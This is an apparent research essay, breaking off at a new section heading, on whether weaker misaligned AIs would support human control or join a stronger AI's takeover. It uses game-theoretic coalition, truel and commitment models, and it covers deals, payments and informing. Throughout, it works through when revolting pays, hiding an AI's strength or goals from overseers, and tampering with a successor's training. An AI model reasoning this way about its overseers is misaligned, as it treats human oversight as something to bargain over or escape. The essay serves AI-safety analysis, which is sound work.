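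In chapter 18 of Leviathan, Hobbes argues that a sovereign gains nothing by weakening its subjects, because its strength comes from theirs. A human king needs farmers, soldiers and taxpayers. A victorious AI might not need the weaker AIs, since it could run copies of itself on their computers, as Filan suggested to Assadi. Humans are more like the king because they cannot copy themselves. As long as they depend on AIs for work, they have a reason to keep useful ones running, though not necessarily with the goals those AIs now have.

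A more basic difference between human control and Hobbes's sovereign is that the sovereign is stronger than any subject, while humans may not be stronger than every AI. Hobbes even rejects the view that a king is weaker than all his subjects together. He says the first disease of a state is a ruler accepting too little power, and he also warns against popular, powerful subjects such as Julius Caesar, who used his army's affection to make himself master of Rome. A very capable AI that runs much of a country's software could be such a subject, and it is an open question whether humans could restrain it.

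But a sovereign gets its strength from its subjects. A king can rule a nation only because enough of them carry out his orders to punish the rest, a point Hampton emphasizes in her account of Hobbes. Human control already works partly this way, because people use AIs to monitor other AIs. Weaker AIs could therefore help make humans strong enough to be worth siding with. Each of them would first want to know whether the others will help. This is the same problem of trust that Hobbes set out to solve, although it is easier to solve when a government already exists and can reward those who help it.

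### Locke's objection

The philosopher John Locke, in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1690), thought that nobody sensible would accept an absolute ruler for the sake of safety. He compared this to taking care to avoid polecats and foxes but thinking it safe to be eaten by lions. He also thought it much worse to face the arbitrary power of one man who commands 100,000 men than that of 100,000 separate men. The separate men may well be dangerous, but they will not all attack at once on one man's orders.

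Locke still wanted a government. He thought people form a political society when they hand their private power to punish wrongs over to the public, but that the ruler must also live under the law. In his view, subjects of an absolute ruler have nobody to appeal to when the ruler harms them, so they remain in the state of nature with regard to that ruler.

Hobbes wrote four decades earlier, but *Leviathan* contains the likely reply. Hobbes thought the worst harm any government does to its people as a whole is slight compared with the miseries of civil war. He also argued that limiting the ruler doesn't help, because only a greater power could enforce the limit, and that power would then be the real sovereign. A judge placed over the sovereign would need another judge above him, and so on without end.

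The argument that dividing power requires an endless series of judges is weaker than it looks. Many countries divide power among courts, parliaments and elected leaders, which can check one another. The claim that living under a sovereign is only a slight inconvenience may be true for most people under most governments. It is much less convincing for a misaligned AI, which could face retraining and might see humans as the greater danger.

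The strongest AI could also be a dangerous ruler, probably more dangerous than humans, so Locke's objection gives a weaker AI no reason to help it overthrow them. If anything, the objection should make the weaker AI more suspicious of an ally that would answer to nobody after winning. Locke's argument supports limited human control, under which an AI could appeal against the people in charge of it, a right no AI has today.

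### A ruler or a referee

The case for human control depends heavily on whether humans would be settling a quarrel between others or pursuing their own. A referee enforces the rules and has no stake in who wins, while a ruler keeps the peace but also protects its own interests against its subjects. Hobbes recognized that this matters for judges, if not for sovereigns. Two of his rules of peace in chapter 15 are that nobody may judge their own case and that nobody who stands to gain more from one side's victory may arbitrate. Such an arbitrator has in effect taken a bribe, so nobody has to trust the verdict.

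Humans can be good referees when two AIs dispute something humans don't care about. Suppose one AI wants to prove theorems, another wants to make paperclips, and the stronger is taking computing time allotted to the weaker. People would have good reason to enforce the allotment, since they would have little reason to favour either goal over the other. The weaker AI could reasonably value this protection even if humans don't care about its welfare.

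When the dispute is about an AI's own goals, humans are a party to it. They decide whether the AI is misaligned, retrain it, and benefit from the result. Companies also have commercial interests. A developer choosing between an old model and a more profitable successor has a financial reason to favor the successor, as CoCo-Q's developer would have had.

Human oversight is therefore closer to a ruler that also acts as a referee. An AI cannot easily choose the refereeing alone, because both roles rely on the same people, logs and access to its weights. An investigator looking into a stronger AI's theft of computing time may also read the weaker AI's records and learn what it wanted the time for.

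## When human oversight protects a weak AI more than it threatens it

Human oversight could protect a weaker AI from the strongest one, but it could also lead people to shut the weaker AI down. Formal models of revolt tend to include only the risk of shutdown. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, describes an AI that earns a fixed reward in every period it runs. In the worked example, the AI values each period's reward at 99 percent of the one before, and humans have a 1 percent chance per period of shutting it down permanently. If it never revolts, it can expect the equivalent of about 50 periods' reward. If it revolts at once, it can expect 99, minus any losses from the revolt. Revolting is therefore better for the AI unless those losses exceed about 49 periods' reward.

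That AI always wins, and it has nobody to fear afterwards. Saklakov leaves the case of several AIs to later work, but the example can be extended to include a weaker AI that helps with the revolt. Suppose the strongest AI then has the same 1 percent chance per period of shutting the weaker one down as humans had. The weaker AI has gained nothing and has lost reward in the revolt. If the strongest AI were half as dangerous to it as humans were, joining would be worthwhile only if the weaker AI lost less than about 16 periods' reward in the revolt.

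### A model of the choice

A slightly larger model can include the chance of losing. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers, because nobody has measured these quantities for any AI. There are five of them:

- *p* is the chance that humans hold the strongest AI if the weaker AI supports them.
- *q* is that chance if the weaker AI joins the strongest AI.
- *d* is the chance that humans retrain or shut down the weaker AI anyway.
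- *h* is the share of its goals that the weaker AI achieves under human control if humans leave it intact.
- *s* is the share it expects from the strongest AI, after allowing for broken promises.

An AI on the losing side gets nothing. An AI that supports humans needs them to win and then to leave it alone, so it can expect *p*(1 − *d*)*h*. An AI that joins the strongest AI can expect (1 − *q*)*s*. Supporting humans is therefore the better choice when

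*p*(1 − *d*)*h* > (1 − *q*)*s*

Suppose humans would leave the AI 5 percent of what it wants (*h* = 0.05) and have a 50 percent chance of retraining it first (*d* = 0.5).

| | *p* | *q* | Value of supporting humans | Supports humans if *s* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans likely to win | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.02 | about 0.067 |
| Humans likely to lose | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0075 | about 0.009 |

In both rows, the weaker AI's help raises humans' chances by ten percentage points, and humans treat it equally well. But the strongest AI has to offer the weaker AI about a fifteenth of everything it wants in the first row, and less than a hundredth in the second. Weak states have sometimes joined a stronger power for much the same reason. The chances also depend on what other AIs do, so *p* is not really fixed.

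Oversight can be very dangerous to an AI and still be worth supporting. If *d* rises to 0.8, humans will probably destroy the weaker AI's goals even if they win. In the first row, the weaker AI would still do better to support humans as long as *s* is below about 0.027. Its choice depends on how the two dangers compare, so an AI that expects almost nothing from the strongest AI can accept a high risk from humans.

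### Why it might stay out

A weaker AI benefits if humans win, even if it didn't help them. Suppose humans have a 79 percent chance of holding the strongest AI without the weaker AI's help and an 80 percent chance with it. Staying out is then worth 0.79 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.01975, and helping is worth 0.02. If helping makes humans even slightly more suspicious, so that *d* rises from 0.5 to 0.51, helping is worth only 0.0196 and staying out is better. Twenty AIs that each add one percentage point could together decide the outcome, yet each has a reason to leave the work to the other nineteen. The reason to stay out is stronger if the strongest AI would leave bystanders alone.

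Some kinds of help raise *d* by far more than one point, most clearly a confession of misalignment. A comment on Redwood Research's proposal suggests that a confession might also make people too scared to deploy the AI widely. If a confession raises *d* to 0.9, humans would have to leave the AI about 25 percent of what it wants, instead of 5 percent, for confessing to be better than keeping quiet.

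They would also have to reserve that extra share for AIs that help. A general rise in *h* benefits bystanders just as much, so it gives an AI less reason to join the strongest AI but no reason to take risks for humans. This is a problem for *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, which suggests that an AI might concentrate on genuinely helping with safety work once humans have met those of its desires that take few resources to satisfy. That could happen if an unmet desire was the only thing distracting the AI, but an AI with other reasons to hide would take what it was given and keep hiding.

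But if an AI's help is decisive, raising humans' chance of keeping control from 30 percent to 80 percent, for example, it should help unless doing so raises *d* above about 0.81. So a weaker AI that runs the strongest AI's data centre or knows its plans has much more reason to come forward than one of a million chatbots.

### What the weaker AI cares about

The strongest AI might give a weaker one something because their goals overlap or because it owes the weaker one for its help. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* treats these separately in a similar model. Let *o* be the share of the weaker AI's goals that the strongest AI would achieve anyway, and *b* the extra share it would give in return for help. An AI that supports humans and loses now gets *o* instead of nothing, so supporting them is better when

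*p*(1 − *d*)*h* > (*p* − *q*)*o* + (1 − *q*)*b*

The weaker AI benefits from shared goals even if it opposed the winner, so the overlap counts only in proportion to *p* − *q*, the difference the weaker AI makes. If the strongest AI offers no reward, the weaker AI should support humans unless *o* is above 0.2 when humans are likely to win, or above 0.075 when they are likely to lose. These limits are much higher than the ones in the table, so in this model a believable bribe is a bigger danger to humans than a moderate overlap between the two AIs' goals.

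Developers could still try to reduce the resemblance between generations by changing the training. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* concedes that this may not work, since an AI trained as a personal assistant may end up with much the same goals whatever the details of its training. The weaker AI could also try to increase the resemblance by interfering with its successor's training. Redwood Research doubts that this would go well, because the developer failed to give the weaker AI the goals it intended, and the weaker AI would have to do better in secret, with less feedback, and perhaps before it had worked out what it wanted.

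The calculation also depends on whether the AI cares about its own survival or only about a cause, such as animal welfare, that humans could advance without it. If humans would give the cause the same 5 percent whether or not they retrained the AI, *d* would drop out of the calculation. Supporting humans would then be worth 0.04 in the first row instead of 0.02, and the AI would lose nothing by confessing.

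Human oversight would protect an AI that cares about itself only if humans preserved the AI. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* suggests an "easy retirement", in which the AI runs slowly in a secure environment. A reader of Lukas Finnveden's *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* (2025) similarly proposed promising never to switch any AI off for good and to run a stored copy from time to time. Another reader replied that an AI in storage can't carry out tasks any more than one that has been switched off. The promise would suit an AI that wants to exist, but it would do little for one with goals beyond its own existence.

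### How quickly extra resources lose their value

Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill argue in Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) that developers should train AIs to get less and less value from extra resources. Their main example is an AI whose satisfaction with wealth of *w* dollars is

*u*(*w*) = 1 − *e*^(−0.01*w*)

This AI gets 63 percent of its maximum possible satisfaction from $100 and 98 percent from $400, so owning the universe would add only the last 2 percent. Suppose it has a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe and thinks there is a 51 percent chance that humans will keep a promise to pay it. It cooperates if 0.51 × *u*(*w*) is more than 0.5, which requires an offer of about $394. If its satisfaction leveled off 10,000 times more slowly as the payment grew, the price would be about $3.94 million. An AI that valued resources in strict proportion to their amount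 would want more than half the universe in return for cooperating, even if it trusted humans completely.

In the model of the weaker AI's choice, *h* is close to 1 for an AI with this kind of preference, because a small concession achieves nearly everything it wants. When humans are likely to win, supporting them is worth about 0.4 to the weaker AI. Joining the strongest AI is worth at most 0.3, even if it gives the weaker AI everything, so no bribe can work. When humans are likely to lose, supporting them is worth only 0.15. The strongest AI can satisfy the weaker one with an equally small concession, and the weaker one should join if it thinks there is more than about a 19 percent chance that the strongest AI will keep its word.

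An AI that is easy to satisfy isn't necessarily loyal and cares mostly about which side is more likely to pay. Forethought sees this as an advantage for humans, because an apparent offer from a rival might be a test and humans can build a record of paying what they owe. If the AI thinks humans are 51 percent likely to pay it $394 and a rival is at most 50 percent likely to pay anything, it chooses the $394 even if the rival offers the whole universe. Forethought's view seems right while humans are secure, but a good record is worth little to an AI that expects them to lose.

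Developers could also make an AI too averse to risk. Such an AI would rather take a 99 percent chance of stealing $10 than cooperate for a 51 percent chance of $394, and it might prefer stealing small amounts to helping anyone. It is also hard to know whether the training would last, because nobody can safely offer an AI a real chance to take over the world. According to Forethought, early experiments on language models found that risk aversion learned with small sums carried over substantially, but imperfectly, to hypothetical gambles with enormous stakes.

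### Deals that lower the risk and raise the reward

Several writers want humans to change these numbers by making deals with AIs. Redwood Research's proposal covers AIs with no more than about a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control of the future, either directly or through a successor. A foundation would hold the AI's payment and keep most of it invested until society was stable and people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. Such a deal raises *h* only for AIs that help. It also gives the AI a stake in human control, because the money is worthless to it if humans lose control.

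*Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* adds a smaller, immediate payment for any AI that admits to wanting a takeover, as a kind of amnesty. This suits an AI with short-term goals, and the paper suggests the payment could be tens of thousands of dollars or more. For the later payment, it considers giving an AI *x* percent of the future's resources if it reduces the risk of takeover by *x* percentage points. Humans should prefer keeping half of those resources for certain to a 50% chance of keeping them all. But the paper argues that people probably couldn't credibly promise so much, and it favors promising enough to make cooperation comfortably worthwhile for the AI.

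The strongest AI could try to outbid humans for a weaker AI's help, with each side raising its offer until both have promised everything they have. The bidding should stop earlier, because neither side will give up more than 1 percent of the future for help that improves its chances by one percentage point, and because the humans and the strongest AI could make a deal with each other instead. A weaker AI with little influence therefore can't expect much from either side.

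Finnveden explains why there might be room for a bargain. If all AIs wanted the same thing, and twice the resources were worth twice as much to both them and humans, any gain for one side would be a loss for the other. If humans offered half of everything, with an even chance that they would keep their promise, and the AI halved the value again out of distrust, the offer would be worth only an eighth of everything. The prospects are better if the AIs have different goals, because each then has reason to fear the others winning. They are also better if the AIs have modest ambitions. If humans stayed in charge, an AI that wanted only a millionth of the universe might get it without any deal, because one person in a thousand might be grateful enough to give it a thousandth of what they owned.

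Finnveden also roughly estimated the effect of an ambitious promise, in which a leading company sets aside 10 percent of its shares for AIs. The promise might have a 15 percent chance of changing a given scheming AI's mind. After accounting for the chance that other AIs would have helped anyway, and that no AI is scheming, Finnveden estimates that the promise would reduce the risk of takeover by about 0.14 percentage points. Finnveden thinks that is enough to justify more work on the idea, though the figure depends on a long chain of guesses.

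### Whether an AI could believe the offer

An AI has unusually good reasons to distrust an offer. Its developer controls almost everything it reads and can give it false beliefs by training it on invented documents. Developers also put AIs in staged situations to see whether they misbehave, so a genuine offer looks a lot like another test. Even if the AI receives the money, someone could later take it.

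Negotiating is also risky because, as Redwood Research points out, humans can remember what an AI tells them, while the AI normally forgets the conversation. A reader commenting on Finnveden's notes added that humans could wipe the AI's memory and rerun the conversation, keeping what they had learned and paying nothing. One remedy is to tell every AI to negotiate as if it were misaligned, so that bargaining reveals nothing until the AI accepts. That protects an AI that turns the offer down, but one that accepts still has to trust the humans.

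Finnveden is hopeful that AIs could recognise real promises from humans. An AI that humans can fool completely is probably not very dangerous, and one that can tell truth from fakery could also recognise a real promise. Small payments are the easiest to believe, because making them costs less than faking the evidence. Promises about the distant future are harder to believe, because the company making them may by then lack the power to keep them or no longer exist.

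At least one small trial has offered an AI a deal. Transformer reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic gave Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, the chance to object to tasks it disliked instead of lying to them. Some versions of the offer included a donation of up to $4,000 to causes it chose. Claude took the deal more than 75 percent of the time, and the researchers donated $4,000. But the money changed its behaviour no more than the chance to take its objection to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. The trial suggests that a model may respond to having its objections heard, but it provides little evidence about the effect of payment and even less about how an AI would choose sides in a takeover.

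Humans also have reason to distrust AIs. Transformer points out that if humans offer $5,000 for every piece of evidence of past scheming, an AI could scheme, keep the evidence and sell it. In a forum discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, a reader noted that employers don't pay workers to report themselves, because people would join a union just to leave it and collect the reward. The reply was that humans would pay first, perhaps giving an AI $1,000 to spend as it liked, and its purchases would reveal what it wanted.

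This removes the reward for a false confession, but it again gives an AI a reason to hide its real goals. An AI that knows people are studying its purchases, and expects them to retrain it if they dislike what they see, can buy something innocent. Some of the help humans want most is also hard to check. An AI could take payment for safety research and hand over work with a flaw that nobody finds for years, which is one reason to delay part of the payment. But a longer delay requires the AI to put more trust in people it may never deal with again.

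### One informer among many

A revolt planned by a group of AIs may fail if even one misaligned member reports the rest. That AI could show humans the messages, hidden signals and security holes the plot depended on. Forethought notes that convincing evidence from an AI that "it or others are misaligned" would serve as a warning without the damage of a failed revolt.

Among enough different AIs, there may well be at least one informer. Finnveden imagines three AIs, each with an independent 20 percent chance of cooperating with humans. The chance that at least one cooperates is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. If better offers raise each AI's chance to 35 percent, that figure rises to about 73 percent. With ten AIs at 50 percent each, it is above 99.9 percent, so better offers can hardly raise it.

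These sums hold only if the AIs decide independently. Copies of one model, or models with similar training, may well all make the same choice, so a million copies might be little more likely to produce a defector than one copy would be. AIs much more capable than people might also find ways to keep each other loyal that nobody has thought of. If all of them do better by sticking together, it is risky to count on one defecting. But each AI does better only if it gets a share afterwards, and the weakest has the most reason to doubt that it will.

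Humans also have to know whom to believe, because the accused AIs could deny everything and accuse the informer. Some evidence would be easy to judge, such as a record of an AI trying to copy itself out of the company's computers, or an experiment showing that it knew the right answer and withheld it. But humans might be unable to settle a dispute about whether a complicated technical plan would leave them in charge. AIs that expected an informer could choose such a plan, though this would rule out simpler ones.

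Informing on other AIs avoids some drawbacks of the other ways a weaker AI could support human control. One report can change the outcome, so the AI can't easily assume that its help makes no difference. It can also report an approach from another AI without admitting that it was tempted. Informing still carries risks, because the other AIs may reveal the informer's secrets in return, and people who find one misaligned AI will probably look harder at every model trained the same way. Capable plotters may also not tell a weak AI anything worth reporting. If several AIs know about the plot, each may wait for another to report it, unless humans promise a reward only to the first.

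## Models of coalitions among parties of unequal power

Whether a weaker AI gains by siding with humans depends on what the other AIs do, and they face the same choice. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*, a 2008 paper by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, models such choices. It examines who ends up in power when any group that is strong enough can get rid of the others and nobody can make a binding promise. The model was meant for dictatorships, but its mathematics doesn't assume that the parties are people.

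### Who would be next

Each party in the model has a fixed amount of power, which everyone knows. A coalition with more than half of the total can permanently expel everyone else, and its members then divide everything in proportion to their power. So each party wants to be in the winning coalition and wants the other members to have as little power as possible, because that makes its own share larger. But some of the winners can then expel the others in the same way.

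Suppose three parties, A, B and C, have powers of 3, 4 and 5. Any two hold more than half of the total and could expel the third. But if B and C expelled A, C would hold more than half of the remaining 9 and would expel B. B can foresee this, so it refuses. Every other pair fails because the stronger member would likewise expel the weaker. All three parties therefore stay. B protects A purely out of self-interest, because B would be helpless against C on its own.

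Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin call a coalition self-enforcing if no smaller group inside it could expel the rest and then hold together itself. The ruling coalition is the least powerful self-enforcing coalition that has more than half of the total power. If no smaller coalition qualifies, everyone stays. Unless some powers are exactly tied, this rule selects a single coalition, the same one that farsighted players reach in a game of proposals and votes.

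Assadi's A AIs reason the same way, fearing that they will be robbed after the humans are. In the model, this fear protects a victim only if the robbers need help from someone who would actually be robbed next.

### Three AIs and the humans

Suppose three AIs have powers of 3, 4 and 6, and humans have 5. The total is 18, so a coalition needs more than 9. Six coalitions smaller than the whole group have enough:

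| Coalition | Power | Self-enforcing? |
|---|---|---|
| Middle and strongest AI | 10 | No |
| Strongest AI and humans | 11 | No |
| Weakest AI, middle AI and humans | 12 | Yes |
| All three AIs | 13 | Yes |
| Weakest AI, strongest AI and humans | 14 | Yes |
| Middle AI, strongest AI and humans | 15 | Yes |

The least powerful self-enforcing coalition has a total power of 12 and consists of the two weaker AIs and the humans, so they expel the strongest AI. The weakest AI gets 3/12 of everything, or 25 percent. If it had joined the other AIs against the humans, it would have got 3/13, or 23 percent.

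The result changes if humans have a power of only 0.5. A coalition now needs more than 6.75. The two weaker AIs have a combined power of 7, enough to expel the strongest, but the middle AI would then expel the weakest. The humans couldn't prevent this, because 4 is more than 3 + 0.5. Any other coalition of the humans and two AIs also has a member that outweighs the other two. The coalition of all three AIs is stable because even the strongest doesn't outweigh the other two (6 is less than 3 + 4), so the AIs expel the humans.

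If humans have 5 units of power and the strongest AI has 13 out of a total of 25, that AI holds more than half and rules alone. The other three parties, including the humans, have 12 between them, so they cannot outweigh it even if they all join together.

Weaker AIs side with the humans only when human power is within a limited range. With AIs of power 3, 4 and 6, that range is about 1 to 6. Between 6 and 13, the humans are the strongest party but hold less than half of the total power, and the three AIs unite to expel them. Above 13, the humans rule alone and the AIs get nothing. Human oversight, in the sense of being able to shut down any AI, looks most like this last case. As the humans' lead over AIs shrinks, they would first enter the range between 6 and 13, where all the AIs gain by turning on them.

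The AIs can do this safely because they balance one another afterwards. Suppose instead that the AIs have powers of 3, 4 and 8, and humans have 14. Together the AIs have 15 of the total of 29, enough to expel the humans. But the strongest AI would then outweigh the other two by 8 to 7 and expel them too, so the weaker AIs refuse to revolt. No smaller coalition is self-enforcing either, so everyone stays and humans remain the strongest party.

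| AIs | Humans | Who stays |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 6 | 0.5 | The three AIs |
| 3, 4, 6 | 5 | The two weaker AIs and the humans |
| 3, 4, 6 | 12 | The three AIs |
| 3, 4, 6 | 14 | The humans |
| 3, 4, 8 | 14 | Everyone |
| 3, 4, 13 | 5 | The strongest AI |

The row in which everyone stays shows the clearest case of weaker AIs wanting a strong human party to last because it protects them. This case requires one AI that could dominate the other AIs, but not the other AIs and humans combined.

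Small changes can alter these answers. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin show that when all the parties are about equally strong, only coalitions of 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on can last. Seven such parties would stay together, but if one dropped out, three of the remaining six would expel the other three. AI companies release and retire models every few months, so an arrangement that protects an AI could easily stop protecting it within months.

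The model also assumes that everyone knows everyone's power, but an AI has good reason to hide its strength. If the AI with power 6 could pass for one with power 4.5, the three AIs would look like the least powerful stable coalition, and they would expel the humans instead of the strongest AI. Weaker AIs that know this should be suspicious of a rival that seems only slightly stronger.

The model also leaves out the spoils, such as the strongest AI's computers, which someone gets when the weaker AIs and humans expel it. If they divide its 6 units of power in proportion to what each already has, the balance among them does not change. But if humans take more than 4 of the 6, they hold over half of the total and no longer need the AIs. The same is true of the middle AI if it takes more than 5. The partners would have to agree on the division before they attacked, and in this model nobody can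 make them keep to it.

The losers may also return to threaten the winners. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) surveys later research on dictatorships, where rulers face revolutions and mass protests as well as coups by their own supporters. An AI that had lost but had hidden a copy of itself could pose a similar threat.

### Caplow's theory of three parties

The sociologist Theodore Caplow proposed a simpler theory in the 1950s, in which three parties each want to control as many of the others as possible. The stronger member of a coalition controls the weaker one, and the coalition controls the party left out.

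With powers of 3, 4 and 5, the middle party would rather join the weakest than the strongest, because it would then control both of the others instead of only one. The weakest has no preference because it could not control either partner, and the strongest has none because it would control both of the others whichever it joined. Caplow therefore expected 3 to join either 4 or 5, so the weakest party is always in the winning coalition. If one party outweighs the other two together, as the AI with 13 does, Caplow predicted no coalition.

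Another sociologist, William Gamson, expected the winning coalition with the least combined strength to form, because each member wants a share in proportion to what it contributes. If the parties' strengths are 3, 4 and 5, then 3 and 4 would join against 5. *On Coalition Formation in Simple Games* (Shenoy, 1978) restated both theories mathematically. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin also assume proportional shares, but they expect no pair to form, because they consider what the stronger partner would do next.

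Caplow's theory leaves open whether a weaker AI will side with humans or with the strongest AI, and it treats being the junior partner as tolerable. The junior role may be tolerable when the senior partner needs the junior one, as humans might need a weaker AI. But the strongest AI could replace its partner with copies of itself, so the more pessimistic model seems to fit an alliance with it better.

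### The three-person duel

In a three-person duel, or truel, a weak party can do well without joining anybody. Grinshpan's *A three–way duel* describes three gunfighters, one who never misses, one who hits 80 percent of the time and one who hits 50 percent. They draw lots for the firing order and take turns until only one is alive. By Ferguson's formulas in *Choice of Weapons for the Truel*, the worst shot survives about 52 percent of the time, the perfect shot 30 percent and the middle one 18 percent.

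The two better shots fire at each other, because each would rather face the worst shot afterwards. The worst shot fires into the ground until one of them is dead, and then has the first shot at the survivor. Half the time, the perfect shot fires before the middle one and kills him, which leaves the worst shot a single chance of 50 percent. Otherwise, the middle one fires first and has an 80 percent chance of killing the perfect shot. The worst shot would then win the remaining duel 5/9 of the time. If the middle one misses, the perfect shot kills him and the worst shot again gets one chance. The total is

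0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 × 5/9 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 0.52

The worst shot loses much of this advantage if the players draw lots again before every shot. It is no longer sure to fire first at the survivor, so it does better to aim at the perfect shot than at the ground. Amengual and Toral, in *Truels, or the survival of the weakest*, calculate that it survives 36.2 percent of the time, against 34.8 percent for the middle player and 29.0 percent for the best. But they also find that the best shot is the most likely to survive over a larger range of accuracies than either of the others. With more than three players, the best shot's position gets worse because everybody else aims at it.

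In the three-way duel, the worst shot's firing into the ground is closest to a weaker AI staying out of the conflict, and its aiming at the best shot is closest to a weaker AI siding with others against the strongest party. Neither is support for lasting human control. The worst shot wants its two rivals to be dangerous to each other, and although it would rather the best shot died first, it can win only if both die. A weaker AI in this position might want humans to survive only until they have damaged the strongest AI. But this hostility follows from the duel's rule that only one player can win. If all three only wanted to live, they could all keep firing into the ground forever.

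The worst shot's advantage also depends on its rivals being unable to trust each other. Amengual and Toral rule out pacts, but their figures show how much one would help. This table is for a game in which the players draw lots to decide who fires next and the worst shot always aims at the best. Each cell gives the percentage chances of survival for the best, middle and worst shots, in that order.

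| | Middle aims at worst | Middle aims at best |
|---|---|---|
| Best aims at worst | 43.4, 48.1, 8.5 | 24.2, 54.1, 21.8 |
| Best aims at middle | 48.3, 28.8, 22.9 | 29.0, 34.8, 36.2 |

If the two better shots could agree to kill the worst shot first, both would gain a great deal, and the worst shot's chance of survival would fall from 36.2 to 8.5 percent. But each does better by breaking the agreement, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so unless they can bind themselves to the agreement, they end up shooting at each other. If the strongest AIs could solve this problem among themselves, a weaker AI would lose the protection that their distrust gives it.

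The weakest player's advantage can also depend on a very small difference in accuracy. In Ferguson's model, three players choose their accuracies in turn before a duel in which they draw lots for every shot. The first picks 50 percent, the second picks 100 percent, and the third picks a figure just below 50. They survive about 25, 33 and 42 percent of the time, respectively. The first and third are almost equally accurate, but the second aims at the first because it is slightly better. No one can rank AIs that precisely. If the strongest AI could not tell which of two others was weaker, neither of them could rely on it to target the other first.

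### When power changes

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon describes two gunfighters who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can make a believable promise to leave the other alone. They can't learn to cooperate by meeting repeatedly either, because the one who is cheated dies. An AI that a rival could delete in a single attack would have the same commitment problem.

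In the model of Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, the fear of being next deters parties from expelling one another even without an enforcer, but only while their power stays fixed. Suppose two weaker AIs, with powers of 3 and 4, and humans, with a power of 5, have expelled the strongest AI. The AI with a power of 4 is about to grow to 9, which will let it expel both the weakest AI and humans. Those two could expel it first, since they now have 8 of the 12 units of power, but the weakest AI would then be alone with humans, who outweigh it by 5 to 3. The weakest AI loses either way, unless humans can convince it that they won't expel it.

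The weakest AI would also be in danger if the humans lost power. If human power fell below 1, the middle AI would be stronger than the humans and the weakest AI combined. So in a group of three, the weakest AI needs humans to have more power than the gap between its own power and the middle AI's. This gives it a reason to want human power to last, and perhaps to oppose handing too much of it over to AIs, but no reason to want humans to have more power than the two AIs combined.

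A party's growing power can cause a war even when everybody agrees on who would win. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) explains why a party that is getting stronger may be unable to keep the peace by offering its rival a good deal now. Once it is stronger it will want better terms, and nothing stops it from demanding them. The rival foresees this and attacks while it still has a good chance of winning. Fearon stresses that the rival may attack even if it doesn't expect to be attacked later, because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept.

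For two patient parties, meaning that they care about the future nearly as much as the present, war is certain when

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*

where Δ is the rise in the growing party's chance of winning and *d* is the share of everything that a war would destroy. Suppose a war would destroy 20 percent, and humans and their allies would beat a growing AI 60 percent of the time today. Fighting now is worth 0.6 × 0.8, or 48 percent of everything, to them. If their chance is about to fall to 30 percent, the AI will soon be able to demand 0.7 × 0.8, or 56 percent, which leaves them only 44. They should attack at once. If their chance is going to fall only to 40 percent, they will be able to keep 52 percent, and they do better to wait.

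Bargains therefore fail because of large, sudden increases in power. AIs may be especially prone to such increases because they improve in steps, as one model replaces another. A weaker AI that sees a much more capable model in training has a reason to help humans stop the training before it is finished. But if the weaker AI were also improving quickly, humans could have the same reason to stop it.

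Some concessions also change the balance of power. A state that gives up a mountain pass, for example, makes its rival harder to beat in the next dispute. Powell credits Fearon with showing that small concessions of this kind need not lead to war if power shifts gradually, because the parties can adjust the terms as they go. But a single concession that shifts the balance a lot can make war the better choice. When humans reward an AI for its help, giving it computing power is therefore riskier than giving it money held by trustees or support for a cause.

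### When AIs can bind themselves

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs might inspect each other's minds or build a joint successor. Either could solve the commitment problem for the AIs that take part, but that would also undo the weaker AIs' alliance with humans. Suppose three AIs have 3, 4 and 6 units of power and humans have 5. The middle and strongest AIs together hold 10 of the 18 units, but without a way to commit, they could not form a coalition because the strongest would then expel its partner. If they merge into a single AI that pursues both their goals, weighted by their power, neither can expel the other. The middle AI gets 40 percent, compared with 33 percent from its alliance with the humans. Once parties can bind themselves, the winning coalition with the least total power is safe for its members, so Gamson's prediction holds again.

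The weakest AI cannot make such an offer, because it and the strongest AI would together have 9 units, exactly half, and they need more than half. After the other two AIs merge, it and the humans get nothing. Better technology for making promises is therefore bad for an AI that nobody needs as a partner, even though that AI has the most to fear from broken promises.

If the strongest AI allied with the middle one, humans and the weakest AI would try to outbid it. They could offer the middle AI half of everything and keep half for themselves. The strongest AI could then offer more than half, and so on. Any division can be outbid, because every member of some majority would gain from a different one. In practice, the side that first makes a binding offer may win. Humans are at a disadvantage if making an offer binding requires reading an AI's mind, but they already have courts, contracts and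 trustees, and the strongest AI has nothing like them yet.

A merger also fixes its terms when it happens. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026) models coalitions whose members act as one player after signing and never revise the agreed division. The paper acknowledges that letting members renegotiate would probably change its results on whether everyone ends up in one coalition. Fixed terms are the attraction for an AI that expects to become obsolete, since a joint successor would keep giving its goals a weight of 40 percent long after its own power is gone. But if the strongest AI runs the training, it can change that weight before the successor is finished, so the middle AI would need to be able to detect the change.

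## Not knowing which AI will be strongest later

Models of coalitions usually treat every party's power as common knowledge. But an AI deciding whether it wants human control to last can't be sure how strong it will be compared with AIs that nobody has built yet. Even a fairly strong AI might therefore favour rules that protect the weak, because it could be weak itself by the time the rules matter.

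### The veil of uncertainty

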